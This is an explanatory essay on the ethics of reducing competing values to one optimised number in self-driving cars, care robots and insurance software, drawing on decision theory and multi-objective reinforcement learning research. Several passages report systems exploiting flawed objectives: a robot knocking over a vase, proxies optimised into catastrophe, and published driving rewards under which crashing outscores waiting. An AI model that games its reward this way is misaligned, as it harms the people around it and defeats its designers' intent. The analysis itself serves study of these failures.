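# The ethics of single-objective optimisation in self-driving cars, service robots and automated insurance decisions

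## What a single objective is and how it settles a trade-off

In single-objective optimisation, a program gives each option one number and chooses the option with the best number. A self-driving car can choose its path this way, a care robot can choose when to call for help, and an insurer's software can choose which claims to pay immediately. The method raises a moral question when the options differ in whom they hurt. For example, a car that passes close to a cyclist saves its passengers a few seconds but puts the cyclist at risk. The question is whether designers may use one optimised number to settle such conflicts between people's interests.

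In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) asks mathematics students at Cambridge what a self-driving car should optimise when a collision may be coming, and offers some candidates: the total number of lives, the lives of the car's occupants, the total insurance payout, or the net benefit or harm to the company that built or sold the car. Some students find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Each candidate suits somebody, and a program could in principle pursue any of them, so the technique doesn't determine which one to use. Chiodo then asks who should decide.

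### Two routes

Suppose a driverless taxi can reach an address by two routes. Its objective, the rule that turns each option into a number, counts two attributes, travel time and the probability of injuring someone:

cost = minutes + 10,000 × probability of injury

The 10,000 is a weight. It sets how much one attribute counts against the other, and because the formula multiplies and then adds, the result is a weighted sum. Route X takes 20 minutes with an injury probability of 0.0003, so it costs 20 + 3 = 23. Route Y takes 22 minutes at 0.00005 and costs 22.5. The lower cost wins, and the taxi takes Y. Now change only the weight:

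| Weight on injury | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 | 22.5 | Y |
| 8,000 | 22.4 | 22.4 | tie |
| 5,000 | 21.5 | 22.25 | X |

The roads and the car are the same in every row. The routes tie at a weight of 8,000 because, compared with Y, route X causes one extra injury in every 4,000 trips and saves two minutes on each trip, a total of 8,000 minutes, or about five and a half days. Setting the weight above 8,000 means judging an injury to be worse than losing that time, and setting it below means judging the opposite. The choice of weight is therefore a moral one, even if the engineer who set it was only trying to make the taxi drive sensibly. The formula also ignores who is injured. The passenger saves the time, but the injury may happen to a pedestrian who never ordered a taxi, and the total would be the same.

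Designers who don't want to trade safety for travel time can use a hard constraint or a priority ordering instead. A hard constraint is a limit that can't be exceeded, whatever the gain elsewhere. If the taxi may never take a route with an injury probability above 0.0002, it can't take X, even if X took only five minutes. A priority (or lexicographic) ordering ranks routes by safety first and uses travel time only to break ties. Under that rule the taxi would also choose Y, even if Y took two hours.

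A weaker test does not require deciding what an injury is worth. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one attribute without being worse on another. A third route that takes 23 minutes with a risk of 0.0003 fails this test because X is quicker and no more dangerous. Ruling out that route makes nobody worse off. But X and Y both pass, so the test cannot settle the choice between them.

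### Where the number sits in a real system

A self-driving car's planner generates possible paths for the next few seconds, scores them and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. Engineers may write its objective by hand, or they may let a system learn by trial and error to maximise its total score from a reward function, which scores each step. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, gives a small example. A passenger who is careful with money, in no hurry and prone to back pain sets weights of 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost saving and 0.4 for comfort. As the car nears a speed bump, braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on those three attributes, and accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car should brake. For a passenger in a rush, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sums are 0.26 for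 braking and 2.76 for accelerating, so the car should accelerate.

Insurance software may instead use a threshold, a score above which the system acts. For example, a model might estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent and send the claim to an investigator if that probability is above 0.7. The threshold implies a relative weight for the two possible errors, though the trade-off is less obvious than when the weight is explicit. An insurer that wants to minimise expected harm should choose 0.7 only if it thinks that holding up an honest customer is 7/3 times as bad as paying a fraudster. A threshold of 0.5 counts the two errors equally.

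Many objectives use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what matters. A care robot can't easily tell whether someone has swallowed a pill, so it might record whether they pressed a button to acknowledge the reminder.

### Three things people call a single objective

Much of the argument about single objectives runs at cross purposes, because the phrase has three meanings.

A single objective may mean one attribute alone, such as speed or cost. Deschamps and colleagues remark that learning agents typically optimise one goal of this kind. Such an objective is easy to criticise, because a taxi that minimises only travel time takes route X whether the chance of injury is 0.0003 or 0.3.

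It may mean a weighted sum of several attributes. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe weighting as the most common way of setting priorities in motion planning. They also complain about it. Suitable weights vary from one traffic scene to the next, engineers misread them, and tuning them takes great effort. (Weighted sums can also miss some reasonable compromises altogether, a limit that belongs with the general arguments about reducing values to one number.)

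A single objective may also mean any complete ranking of the options that one number can represent. This is a much broader meaning, and the planner that Halder and colleagues built illustrates it. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The car must avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority, but it can't do all three. The planner grades each violation in whole numbers: 0 or 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for lack of progress, and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. Driving around the obstacle and returning to the lane scores (0, 1, 1). A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores (0, 5, 0), and one that ends in a collision scores (1, 4, 0).

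That is a strict priority ordering, and a single number can still represent it. Halder and colleagues do this by shifting binary digits so that each attribute gets its own block. In ordinary arithmetic, one could assign 32 penalty points to a collision, 4 to each step of lost progress and 1 to each step out of lane. The three paths then total 5, 20 and 48 points. The worst possible combination of delay and lane-leaving totals 27, so it can never outweigh a collision.

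This method depends on the rounding. On continuous scales, a strict priority ordering generally can't be represented by a single number, because every possible value of the top attribute would need its own stretch of the number line, and the line doesn't have room for that many. Strict ordering on fine scales is also rather silly in practice. Halder and colleagues point out that it ranks a violation of 3.005 on the top attribute as better than one of 3.006, even if the next attribute stands at 100 for the first option and 2 for the second. Rounding fixes this, but somebody has to choose the steps, and that is another judgement about what matters. In their example all collisions share one step, so the ordering doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a dead pedestrian.

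An objection that works against one meaning of "single objective" may therefore fail against another. The objection that the objective ignores safety holds for the taxi that counts only minutes. The objection that enough saved minutes will outweigh an injury holds for the weighted sum, but not for a priority ordering expressed as a single number. An objection to all complete rankings needs a more fundamental claim, such as that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

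### What the objective leaves out

An attribute left out of the objective has a weight of zero, not a small weight or a sensible default. In the speed bump example, the attributes were speed, cost saving and comfort, so a child standing beyond the bump is not counted in either sum.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and a system may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room contains too many other things the robot could damage for anyone to list them all.

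Optimising an objective can drive down the attributes it omits, even though the objective is indifferent to them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. It proves that if the optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If any of an omitted attribute remained, the robot could give up a little of it to gain a little more of an attribute that the objective includes, so the optimisation would not yet be finished.

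Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the best attainable result is 5 of each, a sum of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and, if amounts can't go below zero, reduces the other two to zero, for a sum of 14.1. They find that whichever pair the objective includes, continued optimisation eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

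The theorem guarantees serious loss only if the attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough and no achievable gain elsewhere could make up for the fall. A hard constraint helps because it limits how far the attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can keep revising the objective may end up better off.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's criticism that the earlier model considers only proxies with attributes missing. It finds conditions under which a proxy sensitive to every attribute can still end in catastrophe. In a simpler model from the same paper, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. A proxy that matches these values in the first three cases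 but gives the crash 1.0 is right in three cases out of four, yet a perfect optimiser would choose the crash because it scores highest. This worst-case example shows that such a proxy can pass a test of average agreement, but not how often real training produces one.

### Goodhart's law

This trouble with proxies is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the saying to a remark by Charles Goodhart on monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Goodhart wrote in 1975, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

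David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal behind it, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. Suppose an insurer measures good service by the number of days it takes to close a claim. The proxy and the goal differ a little from the start, so the quickest closures include many claims that were merely simple (regressional). Closing a claim in ten days may well be better than closing it in thirty, but closing it in ten minutes means that nobody read the file (extremal). If quick closure and happy customers both came from having enough staff, making clerks work faster does nothing for the customers (causal). Clerks can also game the measure by closing a file and reopening it under a new number (adversarial). The extremal case is a problem for anyone who relies on trials because,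 as *Embedded Agency* notes, a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and fail only when optimisation becomes stronger.

Goodhart's law is a law only in a loose sense. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak version, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. The outcome depends largely on how wrong the measure can be at its worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. They also construct a case with rare, enormous errors that tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, the same selection drives the goal to its minimum, because the highest scores are nearly all error. A good average correlation between measure and goal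 is therefore weak reassurance about a system that optimises hard. Learning the objective from data doesn't help much either, because systems often exploit loopholes in learned objectives as well as in handwritten ones (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026).

### Four questions for any case

When an automated decision hurts someone, it is tempting to blame "the algorithm" and stop there. Four questions get further.

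Outsiders may not know what a system counted when it made a decision, because companies often keep their objectives private, and some systems turn out to follow a fixed rule and optimise nothing.

An engineer tuning weights, a manager with a cost target, or a regulator might have set the trade-off. It's also possible that nobody in particular set it, because a default value stayed in place.

The total doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. In the taxi example, the passenger gains the two minutes and a stranger may suffer the injury.

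Sometimes adding one more attribute to the single objective, or giving one a larger weight, would have been enough to prevent the harm. But if the car's sensors never registered the pedestrian, or the patient had no one to appeal to, a better formula might have changed very little.

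## Arguments for and against reducing several values to one number

The main argument for reducing several values to one number is that anyone who chooses consistently already behaves as if they were maximising one. This is a theorem that depends on a few assumptions about preferences, and most objections reject one of those assumptions.

### What consistency requires

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices among risky options amount to maximising a number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions, or axioms:

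- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view isn't allowed.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

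A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if a utility function can represent them. This function gives each outcome a number, and the person always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Continuity lets us assign the numbers. Suppose a taxi passenger's best outcome, arriving on time with nobody hurt, has a utility of 1, and the worst, an injury, has a utility of 0. By continuity, the passenger considers arriving ten minutes late as good as some gamble between these two outcomes. If that gamble carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, being late has a utility of 0.999. Ten minutes' delay therefore lowers utility by 0.001 and an injury lowers it by 1, so if every minute counts equally, an injury is as bad as 10,000 lost minutes. This is the same weight the taxi originally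 used, but now it is derived from the passenger's own preferences.

People sometimes read more into the theorem than it proves. It doesn't prove that the values of different attributes can simply be added together, since a passenger may not mind five minutes' delay but mind the sixth a great deal because it makes her miss a train. It also doesn't prove that the preferences are decent, since a driver who enjoys frightening cyclists can satisfy all four axioms.

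The theorem is not enough for a learning system that gets a reward at every step. It attaches utility to whole histories, and working out how much one step adds may require remembering everything before it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward depending only on the latest step exists exactly when the preferences meet a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest version, a person who faces two equally likely trips doesn't care which of them begins with an extra event, such as a hard brake. A passenger who minds the fifth hard brake much more than the first violates this axiom. Designers can fix that particular problem by giving the system a running count of hard brakes.

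### From one person to many

An automated car affects people who have different preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner acting for a group must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities if the planner's preferences and each member's preferences meet the four axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. If the planner also prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

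Because the planner is indifferent whenever everybody is, the planner's utility can depend only on the people's utilities. In a 50:50 gamble, each person's utility is the average of their utilities in the two outcomes, and the same must hold for the planner. The formula that combines the people's utilities into the planner's must therefore preserve averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

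Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is the best argument for adding up people's interests, but it doesn't supply the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so the theorem doesn't determine how many units of a passenger's utility equal one unit of a pedestrian's.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the planner may have good reason to violate the independence axiom. Suppose two patients need one kidney equally. With equal weights, giving it to either patient and tossing a coin all have the same total, yet the toss seems fairer because both patients get a chance. A defender of the axiom can reply that receiving a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism, so the planner should count fairness as a further attribute. This reply keeps the axiom, but designers must then know which features of a procedure to count.

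### Exchange rates that nobody states

A more practical defence is that people who refuse to state a weight still apply one when they choose. If a dispatcher sends a taxi by a route that saves two minutes but adds a 1 in 4,000 chance of an injury, she has treated an injury as no worse than 8,000 lost minutes, whether or not she thought about it.

Suppose that on another trip the same dispatcher accepts a five-minute detour to avoid the same extra risk. She has then treated an injury as at least as bad as 20,000 minutes of delay. If she reversed both decisions, the total risk would stay the same and the two trips together would take three minutes less. Using one weight for both decisions would have saved those three minutes. Writing the weight down also lets a regulator or a cyclist dispute it, and readers can calculate the value placed on saving a life from some published reward functions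 for driving.

The argument assumes that injuries are interchangeable. If the first trip passes a school and the second an industrial estate, the dispatcher may have had a reason to treat them differently, and reversing her decisions would move risk from one group of people to another. The defender answers by adding an attribute for who bears the risk. So the argument supports stating the trade-off, but it doesn't show that two attributes are enough to state it.

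### Whether one reward suffices

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a bold claim for using a single number in AI. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of a scalar reward, meaning one number at each step. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory, whereas earlier researchers had used separate objectives for such skills and struggled to combine them. Silver and colleagues say little about conflicting goals beyond writing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

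"Reward Is Enough" makes a claim about ability, and it settles much less about ethics than its title suggests. A footnote distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis, the older conjecture that every goal can be expressed as maximising reward. The paper also suggests that many different rewards might produce similar abilities, so the choice of reward may hardly matter for intelligence. But the choice matters a great deal to the people around the machine. In one example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need the social skill to encourage young children to make less mess. It might sing to them or frighten them, and a reward for cleanliness alone would rate both methods equally if they kept the kitchen equally clean.

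Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis, as they interpret its terms, holds for exactly those goals that meet the five axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who writes a reward function therefore restricts the goal to one that meets all five, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate.

### Compromises that weighted sums miss

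Suppose a care robot can divide its morning between two residents in three ways, with a score for how well each resident fares.

| Option | First resident | Second resident | Equally weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No weighted sum ranks C first. If the first resident's score has a weight of *w* and the second's a weight of 1 − *w*, A totals 10*w*, B totals 10 − 10*w*, and C always totals 4. The totals of A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Yet C is Pareto-optimal among the three, and a rule that maximises the lower score chooses it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, makes the general point that some of the best available compromises lie where the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal options) curves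 inward, and no weighted sum ranks them first.

The example is an argument against weighted sums only. The lower of two scores is also one number, so a single objective in the broad sense can select C. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes other formulas that do so. The generalised Gini function sorts people's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A and B each get 3 and C gets 4. For two scores, the Nash function takes the square root of their product, so A and B each get 0 and C gets 4.

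A second reply is that C isn't a very good compromise. A coin toss between A and B gives each resident 5 on average, which beats C for both of them, and over a month of mornings the robot could alternate. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether the average has to be acceptable or each morning does. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, and so cares about average performance, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. If we compare the residents' averages and take the lower one, the coin toss scores 5 and C scores 4. If we take the lower score on each morning, C still scores 4 but the coin toss scores 0, because one resident gets nothing every time. Alternating is fine if a score of 0 means missing a snack, but the objection stands if it means lying on the floor with a broken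 hip, because a better average doesn't make up for that.

The reply is also weak because the weighted sum never favours the coin toss over both A and B. With equal weights all three total 5, and with any other weights the sum selects the same resident every morning. A toss or a rota can achieve the average of (5, 5), but someone has to add it separately, for a reason like Diamond's.

Sometimes both the single occasion and the long run matter. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers of different skill who share three toxic tasks. The worst task exposes the most skilled worker to a dose of about 17.5 a day and the next most skilled to about 28. In their formulas, harm rises steeply when a day's dose passes 25 or a month's total passes 400. If only single days count, the most skilled worker should always do the worst task, but her total after 30 days is about 525, which is over the monthly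 threshold. If she shares the task with another worker, that worker exceeds the daily threshold. The most common methods each apply the formula over only one period, so the designer's choice of method also determines which kind of harm is counted.

### Priorities and limits

People who put safety strictly before speed reject the continuity axiom. They prefer a late arrival with nobody hurt to any gamble that adds a chance of injury, however small. No break-even gamble exists for them, so the method that gave the passenger's lateness a utility of 0.999 can't be used. Vamplew and colleagues count this among the main limits of scalar reward.

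Strict priorities between values are not much of an obstacle to using a single number in practice, because rounding lets one number represent them. Halder and colleagues showed this with a planner they built.

Probably few people want the strict ordering, also because every trip carries some risk, so a taxi that put minimising risk before everything else would never make one. People who say "safety first" usually mean something closer to a limit on risk, with speed also counting once the risk is low enough.

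Setting a limit on one value can violate a different axiom, independence. Suppose the taxi must keep its average risk of injury at or below 0.0002 and otherwise minimise time. Route Y (22 minutes, 0.00005) meets the limit and route X (20 minutes, 0.0003) doesn't, so Y is better. Now add a third route, Z (25 minutes, 0.00005), and let a coin toss decide between Z and the chosen route. Choosing X gives an average risk of 0.000175 and an average time of 22.5 minutes, while choosing Y gives 0.00005 and 23.5 minutes. Both gambles meet the limit, so the one with X is better because it is faster. Independence requires the gamble with Y to be better, since Y is better than X and the two gambles are otherwise identical. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

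A fleet manager with a yearly risk budget might find that reversal sensible, but a pedestrian beside route X might not, because she faces the full 0.0003 risk whenever the taxi takes that route. Forbidding X protects her, but it also rules out every gamble that includes X, however unlikely X is, which violates continuity. I think this is a problem for the view that rationality requires the axioms, because safety rules commonly include both risk limits and outright bans.

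Critics of weighted sums object most that a gain in one area can offset a serious wrong in another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection about language models in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, where they argue that a high score on one value can numerically hide a critical violation of another. They want hard constraints on safety, legality and privacy to come before any optimisation. Such constraints need not rule out a single reward, and some researchers working on driving software turn ethical goals into one reward with a guarantee attached.

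### Options that no number can rank

A more fundamental objection is to completeness. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother. The student found neither option better, and the small-improvement test checks whether this was because they were exactly equal. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the options had been equal, he would now prefer to fight. If he still has no preference, they weren't equal, and Wang calls them incommensurable.

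According to Wang, the philosopher Ruth Chang holds that the reasons the world gives us for choosing between two options can run out. The values behind the options are roughly similar, but no precise exchange rate connects them, and the options stand in a distinct relation that she calls parity. She thinks it is always wrong in some way to settle such a choice arbitrarily, and that a machine facing one should stop and wait for a human. Abel and colleagues cite her point that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. They infer that a reward function can express a goal only if the goal makes every pair of outcomes comparable.

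Some philosophers reply that one option is better and the student just doesn't know which. The small-improvement test can't refute them, because someone who is very unsure which of two options is better will usually stay unsure after a small improvement to one of them. The test rules out that the person knows the options are equal, but not that one is better without the person knowing it. Wang answers that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, which shows that the difficulty doesn't come from not knowing the consequences. An opponent can still say that the student doesn't know how much each consequence is worth. Wang regards this as a minority view and chooses not to argue the point.

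If the right weight exists but is unknown, more research might find it, and a designer can reasonably use a best guess in the meantime. If no weight is right, research won't help, and there is no correct value for a best guess to approximate.

Without completeness, a robot can trade its way to a worse option. Let A+ be the slightly improved version of A, with B incommensurable to both. A robot that holds A+ may swap it for B, since B is no worse, and then swap B for A for the same reason. It ends up with A instead of A+ without acting against its preferences in either swap. A robot that keeps a record of what it has given up can refuse the second swap, so the argument shows that incomplete preferences need extra safeguards, not that they are irrational.

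### Keeping the goals separate

Vamplew and several co-authors argued in 2018 that separate rewards for separate goals can produce behaviour that a single reward makes difficult or impossible. Their later reply to Silver and colleagues adds a practical argument that holds even if every objection based on the axioms fails. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to minimise travel time, energy use, and expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. They argue that a system that keeps these scores separate is easier to adjust, explain and review.

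Keeping the scores separate makes it easier to adjust the trade-off between values. The learner can prepare many policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, in advance. Each suits a different trade-off, and the operator can switch between them immediately. A learner that has received only the total has to train again. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and others that watches how a person reacts. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what they want and picks another policy.

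Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. After an accident, a single-objective system can report what situation it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward. With separate scores, investigators can see how much risk the car took to save how much time, and what it would have done under a different trade-off.

The review-and-adjust cycle has three phases. The system first computes a set of policies covering the possible trade-offs, then selects one, then carries it out. An overseer reviews the results, both after incidents and at regular inspections, and the remedy depends on what went wrong:

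- If the trade-off was a bad one, the overseer selects another policy, with no retraining.
- If the system misjudged how its actions would turn out, it needs more training.
- If the objectives left something out, designers must add it and change the system itself.

Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of unfamiliar trade-offs with the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should ask a responsible human or, if it can't, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system should act at once and report the decision for later review.

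Much of the benefit of keeping values separate comes from careful record-keeping, which a weighted sum also allows. An engineer can log each attribute before adding them up, and later calculate which path the car would have taken with other weights. Keeping the values separate mainly helps systems that learn, because a learner can't recover the individual values from the total. Even then, the system may still use a utility function to reduce the values to one number when it selects a policy, which changes when the number is calculated and who can access it. Multi-objective methods also have limits that matter for the car, which has more than four objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues say that most of these methods work efficiently only for a small number of objectives, and that most studies use between two and four.

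### Hard choices that separate scores don't reveal

Wang argues that a system can't identify hard choices even if it keeps separate scores for different values. He calls this the identification problem. A method that lists the Pareto-optimal options can leave two on the list even when the choice between them is very easy. In his example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both stay on the list because each is better on some attribute. Options that are exactly equal in value can stay on the list too. The list therefore mixes easy choices, ties and hard choices, and no later step separates them. Adding weights makes the problem worse, because a weighted sum always returns a winner or a tie.

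He derives three harms from it. First, it blocks attempts to give machines human values. Even if every expert agreed about ethics, they might agree that no exact weights for efficiency and fairness are correct, and a system that needs exact weights can't follow their view. Second, it reduces trust. We would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and people may feel the same about a machine that never hesitates. Third, it can mislead systems that learn from human choices. When someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may prefer it, she may have picked at random between incommensurable options, or she may have thought it over until she came to prefer it. The record of her choice looks the same in all three cases, so a system trained on such records may learn a preference she never had.

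The first of these harms matters more, since it applies to every value system that has several goals and no fixed order among them. But it shows only that the machine's weights are more precise than what the experts endorse, which does no damage when all the weights they could accept lead to the same action. The second harm is less convincing because it depends on a feeling, and Wang himself points out that people have long let ordinary software decide things without expecting it to find anything hard.

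Chang's remedy, human review, is seriously limited in driving, which may involve many hard choices. Wang notes that a car that handed all of them to a person would defeat the purpose of automation and create severe hazards. Human review makes more sense where such choices are rare or can be made slowly.

He proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models with slightly different weights inside one system. It builds on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. In the ensemble, an option is the system's preference if every model ranks it highest, and otherwise the choice is hard.

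In the taxi example, one model might give injury a weight of 6,000 and another 10,000. The first ranks X ahead of Y, with scores of 21.8 and 22.3 (lower is better), while the second scores X at 23 and Y at 22.5 and so ranks Y first. This disagreement makes the choice hard. Shortening X by six seconds lowers its score by 0.1 in both models, but they still disagree, as the small-improvement test requires. If the risk on X rose to 0.003, both models would rank Y first and the choice would no longer be hard.

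Wang presents this as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Someone also has to decide which weights are permissible. If the range ran from 9,000 to 10,000, the choice between the same two routes would be easy. The ensemble shows more clearly than a single weight how much is unsettled, but setting the limits of the range is as much a moral judgement as choosing the weight was.

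Once a system has identified a hard choice, it still has to act, which Wang calls the resolution problem. In his sense, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation. Sartre's student could do that by rethinking what mattered to him, which would make him a somewhat different person. Wang argues that no known technique lets a machine revise its goals in a comparable way, because even systems that modify their own rewards follow rules that humans designed. A machine can toss a coin, but that leaves the choice as hard as it was. He doesn't conclude that engineers should try to build the missing ability, since a machine that revises its own goals may adopt bad ones and would be harder to understand, and some trade-offs may be ones that only people should make.

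### Who chose the weights

Even if the technical objections can be answered and a weighted sum ranks a car's options quite well, the people near the car may still ask who chose the weights. According to Wang, engineers set them by running test scenarios, and much of the research on planning aims to find ranges of weights that keep the car reliable in different conditions. Nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible judgement about how to share out risk. A cyclist's risk may depend on a weight that someone chose because it made the steering smoother. Vamplew and colleagues add that the engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be the people accountable for the system once it is on the road.

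Human drivers don't ask cyclists for permission either, but they make each trade-off in the moment, when asking isn't feasible. A company sets one weight for an entire fleet months in advance, so it has time to consult the people it will affect.

Keeping the scores separate shows the possible compromises but doesn't give anyone the authority to choose among them. Bao and colleagues write that multi-objective learning "preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy". Vamplew, Foale and colleagues acknowledge that voting on the choice is also difficult, since consultation takes time and every voting system has known flaws. A formula meant to represent everyone's interests may in practice represent the average person and neglect minorities. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't specify how much weight each person's interests should get.

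Wang describes a medical case in which the division of labour is clearer. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the journey can damage the liver. For each policy, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled. They identified the Pareto-optimal policies and left the choice among them to the policy community. One candidate ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance, which is a single objective. A car maker could present a regulator with the same kind of comparison for minutes and injuries, and the car would still optimise a single number.

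## Reward functions published for self-driving cars

Researchers who train a car to drive by reinforcement learning write a reward function, and anyone who has its numbers can calculate how much progress offsets a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues made this calculation for published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications, studied ten in detail and could test the rewards in nine, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth. These reward functions were written mainly for simulators. They show how researchers have specified good driving, not what trade-offs companies build into cars on public roads.

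### Is a crash worse than staying parked?

The preference test, which should be easy to pass, compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, so a reward function should give it the higher total. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the car that crashed. One of those seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody, so a fairer count is six out of eight.

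The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, describes a reward function that gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. That penalty equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

Another of the seven, a 2019 reward function by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka for a simulated roundabout, subtracts 10 points for a collision. A car moving at 5 metres per second gains about 10 points every 0.2 seconds. The function also subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second to discourage delay, so the car loses as many points by waiting ten seconds as by colliding. A collision ends the run, which stops these deductions. If something blocked the road permanently, the car would score better by driving into it than by waiting for the 50-second time limit.

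### How many kilometres per crash?

A reward function can rank parking above a guaranteed crash and still score driving higher than parking when crashes are frequent. The indifference test finds the crash rate at which driving and parking are worth the same. Driving at that rate is the break-even gamble of the continuity axiom, with parking as the middle outcome.

Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. Arriving scores 100, crashing halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50, and parking scores 0. If *p* is the probability of arriving, setting out is worth as much as parking when

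100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0

so *p* is one third. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

km per crash = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of trip

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip that ended in the crash. Here the result is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10, or 10 km per crash. A car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked.

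When parking scores zero and the reward grows in proportion to distance, the formula reduces to the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. In the example, this is 100 / 10 = 10 km. To make driving score higher than parking only below one crash per million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of 10 million points.

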